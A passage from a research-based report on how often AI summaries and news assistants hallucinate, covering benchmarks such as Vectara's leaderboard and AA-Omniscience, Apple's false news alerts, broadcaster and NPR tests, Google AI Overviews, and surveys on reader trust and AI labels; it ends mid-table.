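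Another possible explanation is that a model that has spent several paragraphs working out what a passage means includes its own inferences in the summary, and a detector marks them as unsupported. Some of those inferences might be correct and even useful, but the instructions on the harder test forbid them. Nobody has shown that this explains the result.

The detector may also be part of the explanation. FaithJudge, the judge that works from labelled examples, ranks the models quite differently. The next table compares the rates on Vectara's original test with those in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025):

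| Model | Original test with HHEM | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 7.7% | 9.8% |

DeepSeek R1 had the highest rate of the five according to HHEM and the lowest according to FaithJudge. The lowest rates on the poster's list belonged to two other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%). FaithJudge uses articles that earlier detectors had disagreed about, and it also covers tasks other than summarising, so its rates should be higher. But if reasoning models were generally less faithful, both columns should show it, and they don't. The evidence that reasoning makes summaries less faithful is therefore weak. The high rates on long and technical articles are still a good reason to check summaries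 of such articles, whichever kind of model is used.

### Answering from memory

News reports about hallucination often quote much higher figures, such as 50% or 90%. Many of these come from tests in which a model has to answer questions from memory, with no document to consult. One of the best known is *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. A model that can't answer a question correctly should say so.

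The test has two main measures:

- net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer and nothing for a blank. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the confidence threshold set at 50%, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

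The hallucination rate has an unusual denominator, because it leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use in late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference between these numbers means that it answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly. It failed to give a correct answer to 21 in 100, so its hallucination rate was about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. (Rounding in the published figures means that the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

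Although its rate was 57%, the model gave more than six correct answers for every wrong one, because the rate measures only how a model handles questions it can't answer correctly. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rates, at about 4% each, so they gave wrong answers to at most about 4 questions in 100. LFM3-1.7B came next, at 8%. Its name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it presumably knows far less than the other two, but a model can score well on this measure by declining most of the questions it can't answer.

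Developers can change this behaviour quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort, and that accuracy had not fallen.

None of these percentages predicts how often a model's summaries will contain a hallucination, because a summariser has the facts in front of it.

Artificial Analysis runs another test that is closer to summarising. It uses 120 private legal tasks from the company Harvey and checks each finished document against the task's source documents. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is strict, but a lawyer who has to sign the document would probably apply the same rule.

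### Which comparisons across years hold

GPT-5's results show why hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Vectara published a rate of 1.4% for the model at high effort in August 2025 and a rate above 10% a few months later. The difference reflects the change in tests more than any change in GPT-5.

The fall from the 73.1% that Maynez and colleagues found for their best system in 2020 to Vectara's 1.4% greatly exaggerates the progress. Maynez and colleagues used BBC articles and had people mark every unsupported word, while Vectara used short passages and a program that misses many errors.

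Comparisons within one table are much safer, because the documents, the instructions and the detector are the same. The August 2025 table includes one model from an older line, Google's Flan-T5-large, from the same family as the T5 networks that Tang and colleagues counted among the newest in 2022. Its summaries averaged only 21 words, about one sentence, and 18.3% of them contained a hallucination according to HHEM. GPT-5's error rate per sentence was about 0.35%, roughly a fiftieth of that. Even if the detector missed many errors by both models, that would probably not explain such a large improvement. The improvement was measured on short passages, mostly news.

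Scores from different tests can also be compared if the newer test is harder and the score still improves. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This lowered most models' scores. In November 2025 almost every model gave more wrong answers than right ones, but a year later the best model had a net score of 67 on the harder version. That is real progress in answering from memory. It is unlikely to come from memorised questions, because the 86 models tested at the launch of version 1.1 did almost equally well on the published and private questions.

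No comparison of this kind for long documents spans 2022 to 2026. Vectara's first results on the harder test do not include any of the models that led the field in late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Those models may well do better, but the low rates on short passages do not prove it.

An organisation that needs a figure for its own documents can check a random sample of summaries by hand. The length formula also gives the sample size needed, with p now standing for the share of summaries that contain a hallucination. If p is 5.8%, a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad summary, so finding no errors in 50 would make a rate above about 6% unlikely. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 summaries without an error.

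## AI summaries reach the public, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, technology companies began showing the public machine-written summaries, often without being asked. Google tested them above its search results that year and launched them as AI Overviews in 2024. Apple added them to phone notifications a few months later. People also began to ask chatbots about the news. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news, up three points in a year, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026).

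### Apple's false news alerts

In December 2024 Apple released Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on British iPhones. One feature condensed several notifications from the same app into a line or two. Within days it turned three BBC alerts into a summary that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple. In November the feature had condensed *New York Times* alerts to "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

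More errors followed in early January 2025. One summary reported that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before he played the final. The alert it summarized was about his semi-final, so the summary was unfaithful to its source even though he won the final that evening. Another summary reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, when the story was about a different player, from Brazil.

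The errors mostly look like intrinsic hallucinations, with the right names and events in the wrong combination. The small model on the phone worked only from the news alerts, which were already very short summaries, and not from the full articles. Its summaries appeared next to the publisher's logo, with only a small symbol to show that Apple's software had rewritten the alerts. Many readers would have thought the BBC had made the mistake.

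Apple first promised an update to make the labelling clearer, then in mid-January 2025 suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of its software. Summaries for other apps continued, now in italics. When Apple brought the news summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025, users could choose which kinds of app to include, and the option for news carried a warning that summarising might change the meaning of a headline. Labels and warnings make a reader more likely to check, but they don't show whether the summaries had become more accurate. The known errors come from a handful of screenshots, so no one can calculate an error rate from them.

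### Finding a source and summarising it

Apple's program only had to summarise, because its source was already on the phone. A chatbot or search engine that answers a question first has to find something to summarise. It usually works in three steps:

1. It turns the question into one or more web searches.
2. It picks some of the pages it finds and adds their text to the language model's prompt.
3. The model writes an answer from those pages and attaches links to them.

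A retrieval error happens in the first two steps, when the system picks a page that is out of date, unreliable or irrelevant. A summary error happens in the third, when the answer misstates a page. The system can also attach the wrong link. Suppose someone asks in July whether the Mill Lane pool in Harwick is open:

| Error | Page the system found | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Last year's opening hours | "Yes, it opens at 7 a.m. every day." |
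| Summary | The news item about the closure | "Yes, it reopened on 30 June." |
| Citation | The news item, but the link leads to a page about parking | "No, it closed on 30 June." |

The first answer matches its source but is still wrong. A program that checks summaries against their sources would pass it, and so might a reader who followed the link without noticing the date. A more faithful summariser would not help, because the error came from the search. The second answer contains the kind of error that summarisation researchers study, and anyone who opened the page could find it. The third answer is true but hard to verify.

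An answer may also contain something from the model's memory that none of the pages mention. If that information is out of date, the error can look just like a retrieval error.

In 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published a test of how well chatbots retrieve news articles, separate from how well they summarise them. Researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked eight chatbots to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

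Both steps have to work for the answer to be sound. If r is the share of questions for which the system finds suitable pages, and s is the share of those pages that it summarises faithfully, then:

share of sound answers = r × s

With r at 90% and s at 95%, about 86% of answers are sound. Vectara's leaderboard measures only s, because it supplies the passage. A model can therefore score very well on it and still give many wrong answers about the news.

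### The BBC's first test

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, questions about the news. Elliott (2025) reported the results in February 2025 in *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*. The BBC opened its website to the assistants for the test and asked them to use its articles where possible. According to Owen (2025), BBC journalists who were all experts in the subjects of the questions then judged the answers.

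Significant issues were found in 51% of the 362 answers. Digital Content Next (2025) put the figure at 91% when minor issues were included. Gemini misused BBC material in 34% of its answers, Copilot in 27%, Perplexity in 17% and ChatGPT in 15%. For example, Gemini wrongly stated that Britain's National Health Service discourages vaping as a way to quit smoking.

Two of the results come closer to measuring summarising alone. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 19% of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors, and that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear there.

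Pete Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that he had expected some inaccuracy, "but perhaps not as high as we found". Deborah Turness, the head of BBC News, complained in Press Gazette that assistants confuse current with archive material and fact with opinion. Confusing current with archive material is mainly a retrieval error, and confusing fact with opinion is mainly a summary error.

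### Twenty-two broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC repeated the test on a larger scale. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to free versions of the four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not pick them for difficulty. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

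This produced 2,709 answers, which 271 journalists at the broadcasters rated without knowing which assistant had written each one. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues" or "significant issues". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. An answer without a link to any specific page also counted as having a significant sourcing issue.

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The table gives the share with significant issues, with some rows calculated from the counts in the report's appendix:

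| Significant issue | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy, apart from quotations | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Missing context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Quotations (only answers that had any) | 12% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
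| Added opinion (only answers that used the broadcaster's content) | 6% | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |

Gemini raised the headline figure considerably. The other three assistants together had significant issues in about 34% of their answers. Gemini's problem was mainly its sourcing, since it had the lowest rate of factual inaccuracy when quotations were excluded. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers and made a wrong or unverifiable attribution, such as "according to Radio France", in 54%. No other assistant made such attributions in more than 4% of its answers.

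The EBU suggests that the request at the start of each prompt may have led Gemini to name the broadcaster without using its articles. If so, people who ask questions without that request would see this fault less often.

Answers about simple, stable facts had the fewest problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

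### Which step went wrong

The EBU did not count retrieval errors and summary errors separately, but many of its examples are clearly one or the other. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006, almost 20 years earlier. Copilot may have summarized the article accurately, but it had retrieved one that was out of date.

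In a summary for the Belgian broadcaster VRT, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to its source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT left out the 29, an error that changed the proportion from 86% to 11%. Perplexity changed a union leader's words from "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks.

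Other cases are harder to classify. In May 2025, in response to a question from the Finnish broadcaster Yle, ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. The answer cited two pages, one of them Wikipedia's article about Yle. The outdated fact may have come from an old page or from the model's training data, and the irrelevant link is a separate error. Copilot also named Francis as the current pope, in an answer that gave the date of his death.

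In 15% of the answers that referred to the broadcasters' own content, the assistant misrepresented that content with a significant inaccuracy or a faulty quotation. This is the best available estimate of summary errors, though it includes answers that named a broadcaster without linking to any article, where there may have been no source to summarise. It suggests that summary errors account for much less than the full 45%.

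### How far the 45% can be trusted

The figure covers answers to news questions, many about events that were still changing. It doesn't apply to summarising a document the user supplies, a task that needs no search. It also doesn't cover paid products or the models of late 2026. The free version of ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash.

Journalists know their own coverage well and could recognise a distorted quotation or a missing caveat. But their employers have a stake in the results, because AI assistants use their articles and may take their readers. The EBU used the results to call for more control over how assistants use news articles. Project teams checked every significant issue for evidence, which should have removed careless judgements. Even so, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, and the EBU thinks differences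 in applying the scale explain part of this range.

The study also had no human comparison, in which journalists would answer the same 30 questions in a few paragraphs and others would rate the answers blind. Some of the journalists' answers would surely have lacked context too, so the 45% figure does not measure how many more errors an assistant makes than a journalist would.

The BBC took part in both rounds, which allows a rough comparison over six months. The share of its answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a fall unlikely to be due to chance. Significant inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The first round used mostly paid versions, which may hide some of the improvement. On the other hand, the second round's organisers had to fix the questions further in advance, so fewer were about breaking news, which is difficult for assistants.

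Refusals became rarer too. The assistants refused 3% of questions in the first BBC round but only 17 of 3,113 (0.5%) in the larger study, which included some local questions. Answering more questions gives an assistant more chances to be wrong. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots also refused less often in 2025 than in 2024. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard also found that some chatbots mistook Russian propaganda sites for the established publications they imitated.

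No 2026 round seems to have appeared. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the October 2025 results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a separate series of reports on chatbots with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

### One claim in nine in AI Overviews

The EBU left out Google's AI Overviews because they often did not appear for its questions. The Overviews have a far larger audience than the chatbots. Google reported more than 2 billion users in July 2025, and people see the summaries whether or not they want them. Google has said that the Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might" because the model works from web pages.

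For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a program to enter 55,393 trending searches into Google from the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. Searches worded as questions produced one 64.7% of the time.

A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into separate claims, about 13 in each. It then compared every claim with the text of all the pages that the Overview cited:

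| Result | Share of 98,020 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar, for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (A page gave that time for 2025.) |
| Not in the cited pages | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale through AXS. |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (It flies past.) |
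| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. (One page gave 2023.) |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Petrova (2026) reported this figure for PsyPost in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. Xu and colleagues label the third row "omitted", which means that the sources don't contain the claim, not that the Overview left something out. In the terminology for summaries, most such claims are extrinsic hallucinations.

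At least one claim was unsupported in 58.1% of the Overviews. If errors were independent and every Overview had 13 claims, the length formula would give about 78%. The observed share is lower probably because errors cluster in some Overviews, though differences in length also contribute.

The 11% figure could be too high, partly because the program did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social or video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. More than half of the unsupported claims came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so the true rate is probably between 5.3% and 11%.

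Another problem is that Google takes some weather figures from a live data feed, and the forecast had often changed by the time the program saved the cited page. Only 48% of claims in the "Climate" category passed, mostly for this reason. Once Xu and colleagues removed searches for live information from the other categories it affected most, the share of supported claims was between 86% and 95% in 18 of the 19 categories. Health had the highest share, at 94.8%.

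Two people also checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98, including all 60 in the three unsupported categories. That is reassuring, but they checked only 20 verdicts per category, so an error rate of one in seven in a given category would have a 5% chance of going unnoticed.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google responded that an Overview sometimes draws on several pages and runs extra searches in the background. The Coachella claim may therefore be true and come from a page the Overview did not cite. That would make it a citation error, though a reader who opened every link still could not confirm it. The contradicted claims are clearer failures because the pages Google cites as support contain evidence against them.

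The results also show that better retrieval can't solve the whole problem, because a summariser can misstate a good page as easily as a poor one. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims. On average, the cited sites were more credible than the full first page of search results, though slightly less credible than its top three links.

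### Chatbots, search engines and propaganda

Xu and colleagues compared claims with the source pages, so an Overview that accurately repeated a false claim from a page would have passed. NPR and NewsGuard instead compared answers with the facts, regardless of what the sources contained.

They used 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. One blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled. For each story they wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions, in English, to six chatbots and four search engines. NPR also examined the AI summaries that appeared above the results on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

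NPR counted an answer as a successful debunking only if it did all of the following:

- began with an accurate reply or challenged the false premise
- analysed the claim or its sources accurately at some point
- reached the right conclusion

The chatbots succeeded at this about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries succeeded less often, but still in more than half of cases. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

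NPR compared these tools with ordinary search by measuring how often each one failed to challenge the falsehood at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots did better than search results by this measure, and AI summaries did worse. The chatbots' result is more impressive because the rule was lenient towards search engines, which passed with one good link even if a user might click on a bad one first.

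The result for the summaries is less certain. Bing displayed one for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its poor result is based on fewer than 15 answers. Google displayed summaries for 27. A company spokesperson objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The questions aren't typical, but people are most likely to ask them when a false story is spreading.

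NPR did not establish why chatbots did better. They may search more widely or use more capable models than systems that must produce a summary almost instantly, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Many of the failures probably began with retrieval. Even a summary that is faithful to its sources can spread a false story if those sources are unreliable. Meta AI, asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video made to look like its work. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph and again at the end. Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack,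 who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

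## What errors do to readers' trust

Readers of an AI summary rarely know how often the system behind it is wrong, but they still have to decide whether to believe it, check it or ignore it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is on the task at hand. Readers can miss that match in two directions:

| | Summariser rarely wrong on this task | Summariser often wrong on this task |
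|---|---|---|
| **Reader accepts its summaries unchecked** | Calibrated trust | Over-reliance: errors get through |
| **Reader checks everything or avoids the tool** | Excessive distrust: the reader wastes time or loses a useful tool | Calibrated trust |

How much checking an error rate calls for depends on what an error would cost. Checking is worthwhile when:

error rate × cost of an unnoticed error > cost of checking

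Suppose that 5% of summaries give the wrong closing date for the Mill Lane pool, and that looking up the date takes one minute. Someone planning to swim there would waste 40 minutes on a useless trip, so an unchecked summary costs two minutes on average, and checking is worth the trouble. Someone who is merely curious loses almost nothing by believing the wrong date. (The formula assumes that checking always finds the error.)

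Readers' trust can match a system's reliability overall even if they often accept wrong summaries. If half of a system's summaries are accurate and a reader accepts half of all its summaries at random, the reader's trust matches the system's reliability, but on average half of the accepted summaries are wrong. Surveys that ask whether people trust AI summaries in general therefore can't show whether people trust the accurate ones.

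### What readers expect an error to do, and whom they blame

In October 2025 the BBC published *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, a study of British adults. Just over a third, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. When the BBC raised the possibility of mistakes, 84% said a factual error would have a major impact on their trust.

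The 84% comes from people predicting their own reactions, and few would tell a researcher that they don't mind factual errors. Readers also have to notice an error before it can reduce their trust, and most hallucinations look normal to someone who has only the summary.

The BBC found that people who notice an error in a summary blame the news organisation named in it as well as the company that made the assistant. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on a separate survey of 2,000 British adults in April and May 2025, also reports that people hold media brands directly responsible, although 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern AI.

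Readers who blame a publisher for an assistant's mistake often can't tell which of them made it. If a summary attributes a wrong figure to the BBC, a reader would have to check the original article to find out whether the BBC published that figure or the assistant altered it. Apple's false alerts made this confusion worse by appearing next to the publisher's logo.

### Trust borrowed from publishers

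A publisher's name can also make an answer more believable. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, an article for Press Gazette, reported on a survey of 1,000 people in the UK. Trust in an AI answer depended heavily on what people thought of the source it cited:

| Opinion of the cited source | Trust in the AI answer |
|---|---|
| Completely trusted | Over 90% |
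| Neither trusted nor distrusted | About 25% |
| Completely distrusted | About 10% |

Ipsos carried out the survey for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers, which has a clear interest in the result because its members want AI companies to treat them better. The figures support the members' argument that assistants profit from publishers' reputations. According to the AOP's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026), people are also more likely to accept an answer without clicking through when they trust the source.

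The pattern is plausible whoever paid for the survey, but it doesn't prove that the brand causes the trust. More trusting people may give high ratings to both publishers and AI answers. A stronger test would show the same answer to everyone and change only the name of the cited source.

If readers trust an AI answer because it names a respected publisher, they are relying on weak evidence. A publisher's reputation is evidence that its article is accurate, but not that the assistant summarised it faithfully. The broadcasters' test and the study of Google's AI Overviews showed that an AI answer can misstate a good source. A respected name can therefore lead readers to rely too much on the answer, and the publisher shares the blame if an error comes to light.

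### What people say and what they click

Most people now see AI summaries in search results, and about half of those who do say they trust them. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* covers 5,153 American adults.

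Both surveys relied on what people said. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let researchers record their browsing for a month.

| Evidence | Saw AI summaries | Trusted them | Followed their links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute survey, June and July 2025 | 54% in the past week | 50% of those who saw them | 33% "always" or "often", 37% "sometimes" |
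| Pew Research Center survey, August 2025 | 65% at least sometimes | 53% of those who had seen them had at least some trust, 6% a lot | |
| Pew Research Center browsing records, March 2025 | 58% at least once in the month | | On 1% of visits to pages with a summary |

The Reuters Institute's figures are hard to reconcile with the browsing records, although the Institute considers them broadly in line. Suppose the third of people who say they "always" or "often" click did so for only one summary in ten, and nobody else ever clicked. If everyone searched equally often, people would still click on about 3% of visits, three times the recorded rate. People may have counted clicks on the ordinary results below the summary, or remembered the times they clicked and forgotten the rest. The two studies also covered different countries and months.

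The browsing records also show that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. Summaries may not have caused all of these differences, because they appear more often for questions and long searches, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Pew Research Center repeated the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

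Readers who click on an AI answer's sources aren't always checking its accuracy. In the Reuters Institute survey, 46% of people who trusted AI answers said they often or always clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to verify the answers, those who distrusted them would probably click more. Many probably want more detail, although some may trust the answers because they have checked a few and found them accurate.

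Some people say they check answers about health and politics, where mistakes matter more. If they do, their trust is better calibrated than the overall click rate suggests. But readers open a cited page on only one visit in a hundred, so they don't check most summaries against their sources and will usually miss an error in one.

### How use can grow while trust stays moderate

The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The true growth was probably larger, because the question changed from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever do, which should lower the second figure. In the 2026 survey, 60% said they read AI summaries in search results, but 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and only 16% expected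 a positive one.

People can use search summaries more than they trust them, partly because the summaries appear without anyone choosing them. Google puts the summary at the top of the page, and reading it takes less effort than scrolling past it to compare several links. In the six-country survey, 54% of respondents had seen an AI answer in the past week, while only 34% had used a standalone AI tool.

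Many searches also have low stakes. People who trusted AI answers told the Reuters Institute that the answers were fast, and one described them as "usually close to what I'm looking for". By the formula for when to check, accepting an answer unchecked in a low-stakes search can be reasonable even if the error rate is fairly high. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, describes the same behaviour as a threat to publishers and reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

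Readers also miss many errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one summary in ten contains a serious error and a reader notices one in ten of those errors. The reader would see a problem in only one summary in a hundred and, judging from experience, would think the system is 99% reliable when the true figure is 90%.

An average for the whole population combines chatbot users with non-users. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 20% of people worldwide trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. News from chatbots was trusted by 44% of chatbot users and 17% of non-users. Use can therefore grow among people who trust the tools while overall trust remains low.

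The gap between users and non-users has at least two possible explanations. People who already trust chatbots may be more willing to try them, or using them may build trust. The survey asked everyone at one point in time, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show that trust matters more for chatbots than for social media, since trust and use rise together much more closely for chatbots across countries. People usually open a chatbot on purpose, while they often come across news on social media by accident.

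### The same article with and without a label

Researchers can test whether people distrust AI text for its content or its origin by showing everyone the same text and telling only some that AI wrote it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, did this with a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC web page. For half the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a one-sentence note that ChatGPT had generated the report.

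The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, as if about one reader in six had rated it a point lower. The effect is small, but the sample was large enough to make chance a very unlikely explanation. Readers of the labelled version were also less interested in learning about the policy, though no less likely to support it and no more worried about misinformation in general.

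The label lowered accuracy ratings less when people first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news, although Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. Some of the penalty may therefore come from unfamiliarity. At the time, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

Some other experiments found no significant effect on credibility or quality. But in one by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, readers judged headlines labelled as AI-generated to be less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a program had written them. Altay and Gilardi thought readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work.

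A label that lowers trust in true and false statements alike does not help readers tell them apart. It can also mislead them about unlabelled text. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews an experiment with news images in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures, but more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims with labelled ones. The paper describes both side effects as over-reliance. Readers had treated a label about a picture's origin as evidence of whether the claim was true.

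### Whether it helps to mention a human editor

If readers object to unsupervised AI, telling them that a journalist checked the text should restore some trust. In surveys, people say it would. The Reuters Institute asked how comfortable they were with news made in different ways:

| How the news is made | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
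| Mostly by a human, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a human | 62% |

Oversight raised readers' comfort by nine points, but having a human do most of the work raised it much more. In the Ipsos survey, 43% of respondents said they would be more likely to trust the use of AI in news if someone fact-checked the output.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with a less encouraging result. They had 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written, and analysed data from the 34 who noticed the AI disclosures. Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure. One group then read articles with a one-line disclosure, and the other read articles with a detailed one that listed what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

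| | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Chose to see an article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line notice did no clear harm. The detailed notice reduced trust in lifestyle articles and seemed to put people off subscribing, although it promised human review. But its subscription figures come from 18 people who each decided twice, and the overall fall from 50% to 28% narrowly missed statistical significance. All participants saw the articles without notices first, so tiredness or familiarity with the task could have affected the later scores.

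The experiment also did not isolate the effect of mentioning human editing. The detailed notice differed from the one-line notice in several ways, and its longer account of the AI's work may have cancelled out any reassurance from the mention of editors. A direct test would compare two notices that differ only in whether they mention human review.

Some readers may not believe a promise of human review. In the Reuters Institute survey, only 33% of people thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57% among those who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. A promise of review may therefore work best on people who already trust the publisher.

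Even so, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed notice, and many who preferred the short one wanted the option of opening a longer version. Prajod (2026) argues in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* that publishers should let readers choose how much detail to see. Notices of either length also led people to look at more sources. In interviews, participants said they did this out of curiosity more often than doubt, but looking at a source can reveal an error whatever the motive.

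The design of a notice can give a false impression. In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of showing how people and AI had shared the work, with 32 readers. Plain text explained the division of work least well. A timeline organised by who did the work made the AI's part seem larger in articles written mainly by people, while one organised by task made the human part seem larger in articles written mainly by AI.

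### How much of the distrust comes from hallucination

It is natural to assume that people distrust AI summaries because the summaries contain errors. The most direct evidence comes from people who don't use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues asked 2,502 of them about five possible reasons:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
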